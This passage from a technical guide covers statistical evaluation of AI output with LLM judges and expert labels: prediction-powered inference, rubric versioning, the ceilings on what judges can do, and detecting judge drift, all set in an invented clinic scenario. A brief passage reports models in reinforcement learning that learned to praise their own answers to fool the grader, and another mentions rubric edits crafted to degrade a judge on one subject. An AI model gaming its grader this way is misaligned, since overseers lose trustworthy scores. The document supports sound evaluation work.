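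The clinician has time for about 100 labels, so she grades both systems' summaries of 50 visits. She passes 36 of the old system's summaries and 38 of the new one's, a difference of 4 percentage points. The new system leads by 10 points in the judge's scores on the same visits and by 12 points on the other 950. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is $4 + 0.5 \times (12-10) = 5$ points, compared with about 12 from the judge's scores alone.

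A five-point difference doesn't yet show which system is better, and that is useful for the clinic to know before it pays for a new one. If her verdicts on the two systems differ for ten of the 50 visits, her labels alone leave a margin of about 12 points either way. A judge with an $r^2$ of 0.35 would narrow that to about ten points, still more than the difference.

The $r^2$ in that calculation comes from the correlation between the *differences*, which may be much lower than the correlation between scores. Every system writes worse summaries of complicated visits, so a judge whose scores only reflect how complicated a visit is will correlate well with the clinician, but its scores won't help in choosing between two summaries of the same visit.

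Gao and colleagues therefore rate judges and other automatic metrics by the squared correlation between differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. They call this the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*. When automated scores are plentiful, it is roughly the share of expert labels that a metric saves, so a value of 0.4 means about 40% fewer labels for the same precision. Squaring removes the sign, so even a metric that reliably prefers the worse output can have a high ratio. It would still save labels because the correction reverses its preference. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether the metric can be trusted on its own.

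They tested the approach on six sets of human-rated translations from the WMT campaigns of 2022 to 2024. Each time, they treated the full set of human ratings as the truth, kept the ratings of only 20 to 200 passages and used the metric to score 800 more. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. PPI detected real differences between systems more often than the human ratings alone did, and its intervals were narrower. MetricX, the learned metric, narrowed them much more than BLEU did. Even BLEU helped a little, and this is a better use for it than ranking systems. When a language-model judge called GEMBA was used alone, its 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, compared with close to 95% after the correction.

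In the same data, the paired design made the PPI estimate more precise. If the human ratings for two systems had covered different passages, the variance of the estimate would have been 11% higher for English to Chinese, the smallest increase, and 167% higher for English to Russian, the largest. For English to Russian, a team would need more than two and a half times as many labels to reach the same precision.

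The saving ratio also distinguished more pairs of metrics than the measure WMT used in 2024 and 2025. Among 35 metrics for Japanese to English, 500 of the 595 possible pairs differed significantly on the saving ratio, compared with 338 on WMT's measure. Gao and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it a replacement, because the two measure different things. A clinic could use the saving ratio to choose between two judges, but only on summaries it has set aside for tuning.

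All of this evidence is about translation. The algebra carries over to visit summaries, but the size of the savings may not.

### When the labelled summaries are not a random sample

Every result so far depends on choosing the labelled summaries at random. A clinician might prefer to focus on the summaries that the judge failed, since those are more likely to have problems. Suppose she labels 50 that the judge passed and 50 that it failed. At the rates in the first table, she would pass about 42 of the first group and 10 of the second. That makes 52 passes to the judge's 50, so the judge now looks slightly too strict. PPI would add two points to the judge's 80% and report 82%, which is ten points too high.

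The clinic can still use the labels if it knows how likely each summary was to be chosen for labelling. The judge passed about 800 summaries and failed about 200. Each labelled summary in the first group therefore represents 16 summaries and each in the second represents 4, so the pass rate is $(42\times16 + 10\times4)/1000$, or 71%. The clinic can't make this correction if nobody recorded how the clinician picked the summaries.

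Some teams use the labels they have collected so far to choose what to label next. Public leaderboards do this when they collect more votes on models that are close in rank. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that standard PPI fails here because the choice of comparisons depends on earlier votes. Their method divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that comparison at that moment. They also prove that, with an imperfect judge, a platform can't let random sampling shrink to zero and still get valid results. It needs less random sampling when the judge is better. In their synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision.

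For a batch of 1,000 summaries, none of this machinery is worth the trouble. A spreadsheet can draw 100 at random.

### Very few labels

With very few labels, PPI can be less precise than the labels alone, because the clinic has to estimate the weight from the same few summaries. Arawjo addresses this by moving the weight towards a more cautious value when it rests on little data, which loses a little precision if the judge is very good. The usual formulas also assume that averages follow a bell curve. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard PPI test reported too many false differences when labels were few. A permutation test, which compares the result with what randomly swapping the two systems would give, was more reliable but less likely to detect a real difference.

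If the judge and clinician agree on all 30 summaries, PPI makes no correction and treats the judge as error-free. But a judge that errs on one summary in twenty has about a 21% chance of making no mistakes on 30. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial summaries to each condition's labelled set, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing this in the report. These additions leave the estimated bias at zero but keep the interval from becoming too narrow.

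Rare faults cause the same problem even with 100 labels, because the judge's specificity is then estimated from only a few failures, and no formula can make up for the missing examples.

Other methods accept a small bias in return for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. Its total error, counting both bias and random error, was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when the method also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. The improvement is modest, and a clinic that has to defend its figures to outsiders may prefer the simpler method.

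Sometimes evaluators only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that adjusts the limit for the judge's errors and for the uncertainty about them. One of their comparisons used 100 human labels and 10,000 automated ones, much like the clinic. Every practical method, including PPI, did clearly worse than an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. The gap came from having too few human labels, so more automated scores wouldn't have closed it.

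### One calibration for two systems

Teams using the Rogan-Gladen formula may also be tempted to save labels by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on one system's outputs, and reusing them for every later system. This assumes that both rates depend only on the judge. The same temptation doesn't arise with PPI, because its correction comes from the outputs of the system under evaluation.

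The shortcut fails if the judge errs differently on the new system. Suppose the clinic's old and new systems both have a true pass rate of 73%. The judge catches 59% of the old system's bad summaries but only 40% of the new one's, perhaps because the new system writes more fluently. The judge will then pass about 85% of the new summaries. With the old system's error rates, the formula converts this to 82%, so the clinic would see a nine-point improvement that doesn't exist. The smaller $J$ is, the more the formula magnifies such a mismatch.

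Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers. With one calibration for both models, the Rogan-Gladen estimates put Gemma 3 behind by 33 and 22 points, and both 95% intervals were far from zero. The correction increased the error, since the uncorrected scores put Gemma 3 behind by only 12 or 13 points.

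The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, with a $J$ of 0.09 and 0.18, than at marking Qwen's, with 0.38 and 0.53. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at about 14 points, and most of its intervals missed the true value.

In mathematics, the judges' $J$ was higher and didn't differ significantly between the two models, so sharing one calibration between them looked defensible. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the shared calibration put it behind by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other, and both differences appeared significant. Tuned PPI gave a difference of less than one point, with intervals that included the true difference.

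Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each system, along with the difference in $J$ between systems. A significant difference is a clear warning against sharing, but the mathematics results show that sharing can still fail without one. Measuring $J$ for each system also requires expert labels for each, which removes most of the saving expected from sharing. The clinic should label both systems' summaries from the start.

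### A ceiling for judges that are no better than the system

Expert labels are scarcest for the newest and best systems, which are also the hardest for an automated judge to assess. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the system it scores can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, whatever correction a team uses.

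A small calculation shows where the half comes from. Suppose 90% of a system's outputs pass and the judge is right about 90% of them. Out of 100 outputs, it makes ten mistakes. If it used all ten to wave through the ten bad outputs, it would pass everything and be worthless. The most useful pattern is the opposite, in which it catches all ten bad outputs and wrongly fails ten good ones. Even then $r^2$ is only 0.44, so the judge saves at most 44% of the labels. For a failure rate of $f$ and a judge that is wrong equally often, the best possible value is

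$$r^2 = \frac{1-2f}{2(1-f)}$$

which approaches one half as failures become rarer but never reaches it.

The clinic's judge is right about 84% of summaries, and the system's pass rate is about 72%, so the ceiling doesn't apply yet. It will apply if the clinic keeps the same judge and improves the system until 90% of summaries pass. As the summaries improve, the judge has to improve too to save the same number of labels. The theorem holds however strong the models are, but the ceiling doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the system under test. The ceiling is hardest to avoid when a model judges its own successor.

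### A precise answer to the old question

PPI and the Rogan-Gladen formula both correct the judge's results towards the expert labels. They treat those labels as true, even where the experts made mistakes or disagreed, and neither method can detect when the labels are based on criteria the clinic no longer uses.

Suppose the clinic makes the reason for every medication change mandatory and runs the judge again under the new rubric. The judge applies it well. Its pass rate drops to 44% on the 100 labelled summaries and 45% on the other 900. But the clinician gave her labels under the old rubric, and they still say 71%. PPI compares the two, concludes that the judge has become 27 points too strict, and adds the 27 points back:

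$$0.45 + (0.71 - 0.44) = 0.72$$

The result is 72%, the same as before the change. The judge had measured the effect of the new requirement correctly, but the correction removed it. Tuning the weight doesn't help, because it only moves the answer closer to the clinician's old 71%.

The estimate would be unbiased for a standard that the clinic has given up. The sample would still be random and the interval reasonable, so nothing in the output would look wrong. More automated scores would only make the estimate for the old standard more precise. The clinic needs the clinician's verdicts on the new requirement before it can correct anything, and the software should reject any combination of labels and scores from different rubric versions.

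## Changing the criteria without losing comparability

The pass rate on the clinic's dashboard fell from 78% last month to 72% this month. (All the clinic's figures in this section are invented.) In between, the clinic replaced the system that writes its summaries and moved to version 2 of the rubric, which adds a mandatory criterion that the summary give the reason for every medication change. Anyone who sees only the dashboard will probably think the new system is worse.

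To check, the clinic has both systems summarise the same 1,000 visits and scores all 2,000 summaries under both versions of the criteria, using the same judge model. It then corrects each pass rate with expert labels assigned under the same version.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Effect of the stricter rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 78% | 61% | −17 points |
| New system | 84% | 72% | −12 points |
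| **Effect of the new system** | **+6 points** | **+11 points** | |

The new system scores 6 points higher than the old one under version 1 of the standard and 11 points higher under version 2. The dashboard showed a fall because it compared the old system's score under version 1 with the new system's score under version 2, which is stricter.

### Why the split depends on the order

The clinic might want to say how much of the six-point fall came from the system and how much from the rubric. If it counts the change of system first, the answer is

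$$(84-78)+(72-84) = 6-12 = -6$$

If it counts the change of rubric first, the answer is

$$(61-78)+(72-61) = -17+11 = -6$$

Both are correct. They differ because the new requirement lowers the old system's score more. Of the old system's summaries that pass version 1, 22% lack a reason for a medication change, compared with 14% of the new system's. The two orders would agree only if the requirement lowered both systems' scores by the same number of points.

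The relevant figure is +6 if the clinic wants to know whether the new system improved results under the standard in force when it placed the order, and +11 if it wants to know which system serves its doctors better now. Averaging the two orders gives +8.5 for the system and −14.5 for the rubric, but the clinic probably has no question for which 8.5 is the right figure. Publishing all four pass rates is the safest course.

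The difference between 6 and 11 is uncertain. With 100 expert-graded summaries from each system, the labels alone would give it a margin of error of about ten points. Larger differences can reverse a ranking. If the new system had scored 58% under version 2, it would have been better under the old criteria but worse under the new ones.

### Which labels survive a change

The clinic can fill in the table only if it has kept its transcripts, outputs and labels, and knows which rubric each label followed. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* shows a strict way to record this. Its program saves the rubric, including its rules for evidence, as a single file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The program then reuses that file for every text.

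The judge's prompt needs its own version number, because it can change while the requirement stays the same. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) kept people's ratings of student essays fixed and added context and three example essays to the rubric given to two models from 2024. For word choice in one set of essays, the same additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with the raters (Kendall's τ) from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.55 to 0.51.

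When the rubric itself changes, the type of change determines how much grading the clinician has to repeat.

| Change | Example | Expert labels that survive | What she grades again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Gives the dose" becomes "states the dose" | All, if the meaning is the same | A sample, as a check |
| Threshold | "Two tablets" no longer counts as a dose | Failures if the rule is stricter, passes if it is more lenient | The other labels on that criterion |
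| New criterion | The reason for every medication change | All | Only the new criterion |
| Dropped criterion | "States each fact only once" | All on the other criteria | Nothing |
| New weight | The criterion on urgent symptoms becomes mandatory | All | Nothing |

The last two changes need only a recalculation, as when the clinic changes the importance of a nugget. All of this requires a separate label for each criterion.

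Suppose the clinician has already graded both systems' summaries of 50 visits under version 1, and 81 of the 100 summaries passed. The other 19 also fail version 2, so she doesn't need to regrade them to calculate the new pass rate. If the doctor changed a medication in about 60% of the visits, only about 49 of the 81 need a check for the new criterion.

People can easily mistake a change of threshold for a change of wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, three annotators confirmed that each rewritten policy matched the original in force ("must" or "should"), scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and implied threshold. The clinic can use these as a checklist, and should treat an edit that changes any of them as more than a change of wording.

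The clinic should rerun the judge even when new wording keeps the same meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 880 items with two wordings of each instruction, explains that ordinary validation can miss the effect of wording because a judge can agree with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items. The effect may be smaller for stronger judges. In the study of safety judges, equivalent rewrites changed no more verdicts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a large model, than its normal variation would explain.

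The clinic's version 1.2 was an exception to the table. It made a threshold more lenient, but all the clinician's labels remained valid because she had already been applying the more lenient one.

### Moving from one version to the next

Before relying on the surviving labels, the clinician takes a random sample of the summaries she has already graded, called an *overlap sample*, and regrades it under the new criteria without seeing her earlier labels. If she picked the summaries whose labels she expected to change, she would exaggerate the effect of the new criteria.

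After a change of wording, relabeling 30 summaries on five criteria gives 150 labels to compare with the old ones. Even if the meaning hasn't changed, she should expect three or four to differ, based on the 2.3% rate of slips that the clinic found when two doctors graded the same summaries. A dozen differences on a single criterion would suggest that the edit changed its meaning. If none of the 30 labels on a criterion changes, up to about 10% of the labels she didn't recheck on that criterion could still be wrong under the new wording, at 95% confidence.

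Before using any new criterion, the clinic tests the judge on summaries whose correct verdicts it knows. The judge then re-scores the stored summaries. If it assesses one criterion per call, adding a criterion takes 2,000 calls for the two systems. The earlier verdicts on the other criteria remain usable as long as the supplier hasn't altered the model.

For one reporting period, the dashboard should show both versions: 78% and 84% under version 1, and 61% and 72% under version 2. After that, it can show only version 2, with a visible break where the version 1 line ends.

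Sometimes the clinic should start a new series instead. If it decides to send the summaries to patients rather than doctors, the rubric will measure a different *construct*, the underlying quality that the scores are meant to represent. A 50% pass rate for patients' summaries can't be meaningfully compared with 72% for doctors' summaries. The boundary between a stricter standard and a new construct isn't sharp, but grading the same summaries under both rubrics can help distinguish them. If the summaries that do well under the old rubric don't tend to do well under the new one, plotting the scores as one continuous line would be misleading.

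### What test linking can and can't do

Exam boards have a similar problem because they must keep writing new questions. They use *equating* to adjust scores for differences in difficulty between editions of a test. If the adjustment succeeds, nobody gains from taking the easier edition (Kolen, 2025, *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*). Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) describe the goal in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* as scores that keep the same meaning over time. *Linking* is the broader term for relating scores from different tests.

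Linking two tests requires them to share something, usually some of the questions or some of the people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) linked sets of benchmark questions by having the same language models answer all of them, which is rarely feasible with human examinees. The clinic's overlap sample works much the same way, with summaries in place of examinees and rubric versions in place of tests. Grading a summary doesn't change it, so the clinic can grade the same summary under as many versions as it likes.

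But equating requires both versions to measure the same thing, and version 2 is designed to measure something more. Adding a criterion can change a test's content, difficulty and reliability, and *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) states that no equating procedure works adequately when tests differ markedly in any of these.

The conversion must also be the same for every group of test-takers, but in the clinic's table it is not. The old system's score fell 17 points when the rubric changed. A conversion based on that drop would turn the new system's 84% into 67%, five points below its actual score of 72%.

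A formula for converting old scores to new ones would also soon become inaccurate. A developer can add "give the reason for every medication change" to a system's prompt in a minute, and the gap between the system's scores under the two versions of the criteria may then almost disappear. The clinic therefore shouldn't publish such a formula. It can re-score the original summaries instead, an option exam boards lack because they can't ask last year's students to take this year's test under the same conditions.

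Exam boards have also learned that minor changes to a test can distort a trend in its scores. Reading scores in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US testing programme, appeared to drop steeply between 1984 and 1986. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) investigated the drop. According to Education Week (1990), it found that reading had declined only slightly and that much of the apparent fall probably came from asking the old questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) later described such changes as "seemingly insubstantial", and rearranging the criteria in a judge's prompt is the same kind of change.

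The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". It also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. The clinic could likewise score a new criterion for two months before including it in the published trend.

### A stable core and a changing layer

AIR's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a dilemma in which NAEP's tests become outdated if nobody revises them, but must stay the same to measure change. NAEP has dealt with this by running two series. According to NAGB, the board that oversees NAEP, the long-term series allows comparisons back to the early 1970s, while the trends in the main series begin in the early 1990s. The two series use different scales, and their trends don't quite match where they overlap.

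Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey research on rubrics in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and suggest keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety stable while allowing detailed checklist items to change. They warn that continuously changing a rubric makes it hard to compare different models, or checkpoints (saved states of one model during training), because a higher score may reflect a different standard instead of a better model. They also acknowledge that nobody has a well-developed method for deciding which criteria to keep stable.

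The clinic can use its two mandatory criteria, medication details and attributing conditions to the right person, as the core, because its version 1 pass rate already depends on them. If it keeps them unchanged, the core pass rates are 78% and then 84%, and the clinic can continue the series for years. The reason for a medication change goes into the changing layer, along with requirements that depend on who reads the summary or what else is in the patient's file.

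A trend based on only two core criteria is a weak measure of overall quality. Adding criteria to the core makes the trend more informative but the rubric harder to update. If nearly every summary comes to pass the core criteria, the trend can still show a decline but hardly any improvement.

The survey gives a theoretical argument for changing criteria. For any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible definition of quality has no correlation with the scores from that list. A fixed rubric can therefore fail completely, but the argument doesn't show how badly a rubric for one narrow task is likely to do. It supports having a changing layer in the clinic's rubric, but only weakly supports giving up the core.

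### When the rubric changes during training

Some developers change criteria far more often than a clinic would. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards answers that score higher. If the scores come from a rubric, the model can learn to exploit gaps in the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own answers, which often fooled the grader.

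The OnlineRubrics method adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares pairs of answers to the same request, one from the model being trained and one from a comparison model, such as the same model before training. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. The original, human-written criteria stay in place.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and evaluated it on tests that did not change during training. The last column gives results for the version that compared the current model with its previous state.

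| Test | Before training | Fixed human rubrics | Added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, score on human-written criteria | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Science and mathematics, score on human-written criteria | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |

The 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points after the adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The first two rows are better evidence because those tests included none of the added criteria, and they show a gain of a little over two points.

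A score on the growing rubric would have been almost impossible to interpret. Adding criteria that expose the current model's faults could lower its score even as it improved, and adding criteria that reward its new habits could raise the score without any improvement.

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) went further by training the model to write the rubrics itself. Qwen3-8B alternated between 50 steps of learning to answer and 50 steps of learning to write a rubric for each question, while a smaller judge stayed frozen. A rubric received a higher reward if it led the judge to score the better of two answers higher. No person decided which answer was better, and one of the methods used to decide assumed that answers from later in training were better than earlier ones. The gap between the two scores could therefore grow just because the rubrics had learned to favour recent answers.

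The evidence of improvement comes from 12 external benchmarks, on which the trained model averaged 69.3%. It averaged 68.3% when the rubric writer was trained first and then kept fixed, and 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The one-point advantage over a fixed rubric writer is small, since changing only the length of the alternating blocks produced averages from 67.9% to 69.3%.

The rubrics also became more specific. After training, 19% of criteria contained an expected value, such as a maximum area of 144, compared with 7% for the untrained model. An expected value makes a small judge's task easier, but if it is wrong, the judge will reward the wrong answer.

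Testing the evaluator is not enough either. Li and colleagues also trained a model with a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single number. On a standard test, this reward model picked the better answer far more reliably than their rubrics (86.4% against 46.0%), but the model trained with it had the lowest average score of all, 59.7%.

A clinic does something similar by hand if it adds a criterion whenever it notices a fault, then edits the system's prompt to fix it. For its external test, the clinic can apply the core criteria to visits that nobody uses for tuning.

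Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose a way to measure how far a criterion has drifted during training. The same fixed set of outputs gets scores at the start ($s_0$) and again later ($s_t$):

$$\text{drift} = 1-\text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

They have not yet tested the measure, and it does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If every output scores exactly one point lower than before, the correlation is still 1 and the drift is 0, so the clinic would also have to compare the average scores.

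### Who may change a criterion

Suppose the clinic agreed to keep the new system only if at least 75% of its summaries passed version 2. The result is 72%. The supplier now argues that "two tablets" should count as a dose after all, which would raise the figure to 76%.

The supplier may be right about the tablets, but anyone who knows the results can search for a change that improves them. Version 2 has six criteria, so there are 63 ways to choose which ones count, even before anyone edits the wording. Banning all changes after seeing results would be too strict, because people discover many of their criteria by grading outputs. The clinic needs rules that let it revise the criteria after seeing a result but keep that result as originally recorded.

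The requirement owner still approves every change, but anyone, including nurses, patients and the supplier, should be able to propose one. Shan and Shao warn that a rubric can turn an institution's biases into what looks like an objective standard. They recommend involving the people affected, giving them a formal way to contest criteria, and keeping the criteria open to audit.

The owner should first compare the old and new wording without seeing any scores. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a similar procedure for rubrics that language models write. A model compares each proposed revision with the frozen original and lists any requirement that the revision loses, weakens, broadens or duplicates. The model may not use answers, scores or preference labels. This prevents the reviewer from choosing wording by its effect on the scores, but nobody has shown that it stops a person with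 a stake in the result from biasing the comparison.

After this first decision, the owner can check how many labels the change affects, but she doesn't need to know which system benefits until the new version is final.

She should also see the effect on different types of visit. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9%, while its results on general benchmarks stayed the same. An innocent edit could cause a similar but smaller problem, for instance by affecting only visits about blood thinners.

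An approved change should take effect in the next reporting period and apply to every system. If the owner accepts "two tablets", the clinic issues version 2.1 and re-scores both systems. The new system rises from 72% to 76% and the old one from 61% to 66%, so the new system's lead shrinks from 11 points to 10. The dashboard shows the results under both versions of the criteria, and the clinic keeps the record that the new system missed its target under version 2. The clinic can keep the new system anyway, but it has to give its reasons.

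## Telling a worse system from a changed judge

In September the clinic's judge passes 77% of 1,000 summaries, and in October it passes 70% of another 1,000 (these figures are also invented). Nobody at the clinic has changed the rubric, the judge's prompt or the system, but the judge and the system both run on models that outside companies can update. The system may therefore have become worse, or the judge may have changed.

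The clinic kept September's summaries, so it can run October's judge on them. If 77% still pass, the judge is probably unchanged, and either the system has got worse or October's visits were harder to summarise. If only 71% pass, the change in the judge accounts for six points of the seven-point drop. This comparison is mostly enough for a monthly batch, but a team that scores outputs all day and wants an early alarm needs a method it can check continuously.

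### How a judge changes unannounced

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much a new model version can move scores. Language models marked 977 essays by Brazilian students on a 1,000-point scale. In all five comparisons between an older model and its successor, the average mark shifted, by 19 to 133 points. Three of the newer models were harsher and two were more lenient, so the clinic can't assume that an updated judge is stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, the largest shift. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 could have mistaken that drop for a decline in its pupils' writing.

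The usual protection is to *pin* the model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of a general name that the provider can reassign. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers in the study offered versioned names, and five of them documented versions that customers could pin. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the named model was the one answering a request.

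The provider can also change the hardware and software that run a pinned model, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. A pinned version can become unavailable, too. One of Sunkavalli's judges stopped answering partway through the study because its provider had restricted access to older models.

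### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The clinic could re-score some old summaries with its judge every week and raise an alarm whenever an ordinary significance test gives a p-value below 0.05. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or about 93%.

When each test adds new data to the old, the tests aren't independent, so the risk of a false positive grows more slowly. It still approaches 100% if the data keep arriving, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test's false-positive rate rose far above 5%, while the rate for a test designed for repeated checking stayed below 5%.

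### A running bet

The *e-process* is a method of the second type. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has become harsher. In each round, the judge re-scores an old summary, and the gambler wins money if the score is lower than expected and loses if it is higher. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, and no betting strategy can raise the gambler's average wealth above $1.

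The gambler therefore has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $40 would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Checking the wealth doesn't alter the game, so the limit holds even if someone checks after every round. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls this rule Ville's inequality and notes its older name, the theorem of gamblers' ruin. Reaching $40 is strong evidence that the game isn't fair, and therefore that the judge has changed.

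### Two alarms and a verdict

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used two e-processes to separate a worse system from a changed judge:

1. A cheap judge scores every new output.
2. A stronger, more expensive judge scores a random share of them, 30% in Li's main setup. These scores correct the cheap ones, much as expert labels do in PPI.
3. The main e-process bets that quality has fallen. It keeps a separate bet for each combination of criterion and topic, because a fall in one topic can vanish in the overall average. When Li used one bet per criterion for all topics together, it never detected a mild fall of this kind.
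4. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of outputs with frozen expert labels. After every fifth new output, the strong judge re-scores one anchor, drawn at random.
5. A second e-process bets that the gap between the judge's scores and the expert labels has changed.
6. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and returns a verdict of "none", "system" or "judge".

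The anchors are old texts, so a worse system can't affect their scores. Only a change in the judge can.

Scores and labels run from 0 to 1. If $y$ is the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ the expert label, Li rescales the gap between them to

$$g = \frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

and calls its average at the start the baseline, $g_0$. In the bet that the judge has become harsher, each re-scored anchor multiplies the wealth by

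$$1+\lambda\,(g_0-g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the program sets from earlier anchors only. A second bet, on leniency, reverses the sign.

Suppose the judge becomes 0.10 harsher on every anchor, and ignore all other variation. The rescaled gap falls by half that amount, 0.05, so with a bet of 1 each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.05. The alarm threshold is $2R/\alpha$, where $R$ is the number of criteria, the 2 stands for the two directions, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm. With one criterion and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the threshold is 40, and the wealth passes it after

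$$\frac{\ln 40}{\ln 1.05} \approx 75.6$$

or 76 anchors. At one anchor for every five outputs, that is 380 outputs. Real scores vary, so the gambler also has losing rounds. If the rescaled gaps had a standard deviation of 0.2, the alarm would typically take about 125 anchors.

The expert labels cancel out of this calculation. If the judge's scores drop by 0.10, the gap changes by 0.10 whatever the labels are, so the judge's own earlier scores would be enough to detect a change. The clinic needs the labels to find out whether the changed judge agrees more or less with the clinician than before.

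A harsher judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, so the main alarm may go off first. Li's rule therefore waits for a *guard window* of $W$ outputs before it attributes a fall to the system:

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | none |
| The anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, or at most $W$ outputs after it, or on its own | judge |
| The main alarm goes off, and no anchor alarm follows within $W$ outputs | system |

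With a window of 300 outputs, a main alarm at output 900 leads to the verdict "system" only if there is no anchor alarm by output 1,200. If both the system and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because the main alarm relied on scores from a judge the team can no longer trust.

### What Li tested

Li's experiments replayed stored scores instead of monitoring a live product. The scores were for chatbot answers (from the HelpSteer2 dataset) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), all of which people had rated. Each run had 1,200 outputs, with any change starting at output 300. Li simulated a worse system by switching one topic to poor outputs that the cheap judge had overrated.

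Two of the judge changes used scores from real models. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed but received a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. With 200 anchors and, for the stricter prompt, a guard window of 300, the intended verdicts came out this often:

| Condition | Intended verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
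|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Worse system | system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge model | judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt and worse system | judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The new model was more lenient, and the main alarm responds only to falling scores, so this change could hardly have led to the verdict "system". The stricter prompt is a better test because it could set off both alarms. On HelpSteer2, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 such runs and wrongly "system" in the other ten. But in 53 of those 110 runs the system had also become worse, which the verdict didn't reveal.

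On TL;DR the same prompt lowered scores more, by 0.10 to 0.23 depending on the criterion, and the anchor alarm came sooner, with a median delay of 205 outputs compared with 370 on HelpSteer2. Large changes in a judge are therefore easier to attribute than small ones.

Li also ran an ordinary z-test on the same anchor scores, rerunning it on a rolling window of recent scores each time a new one arrived. It raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the e-process on both. But the e-process was slower to detect the new model on HelpSteer2, taking a median of 498 outputs, or about two weeks' work at the clinic, compared with 130 for the z-test when it succeeded.

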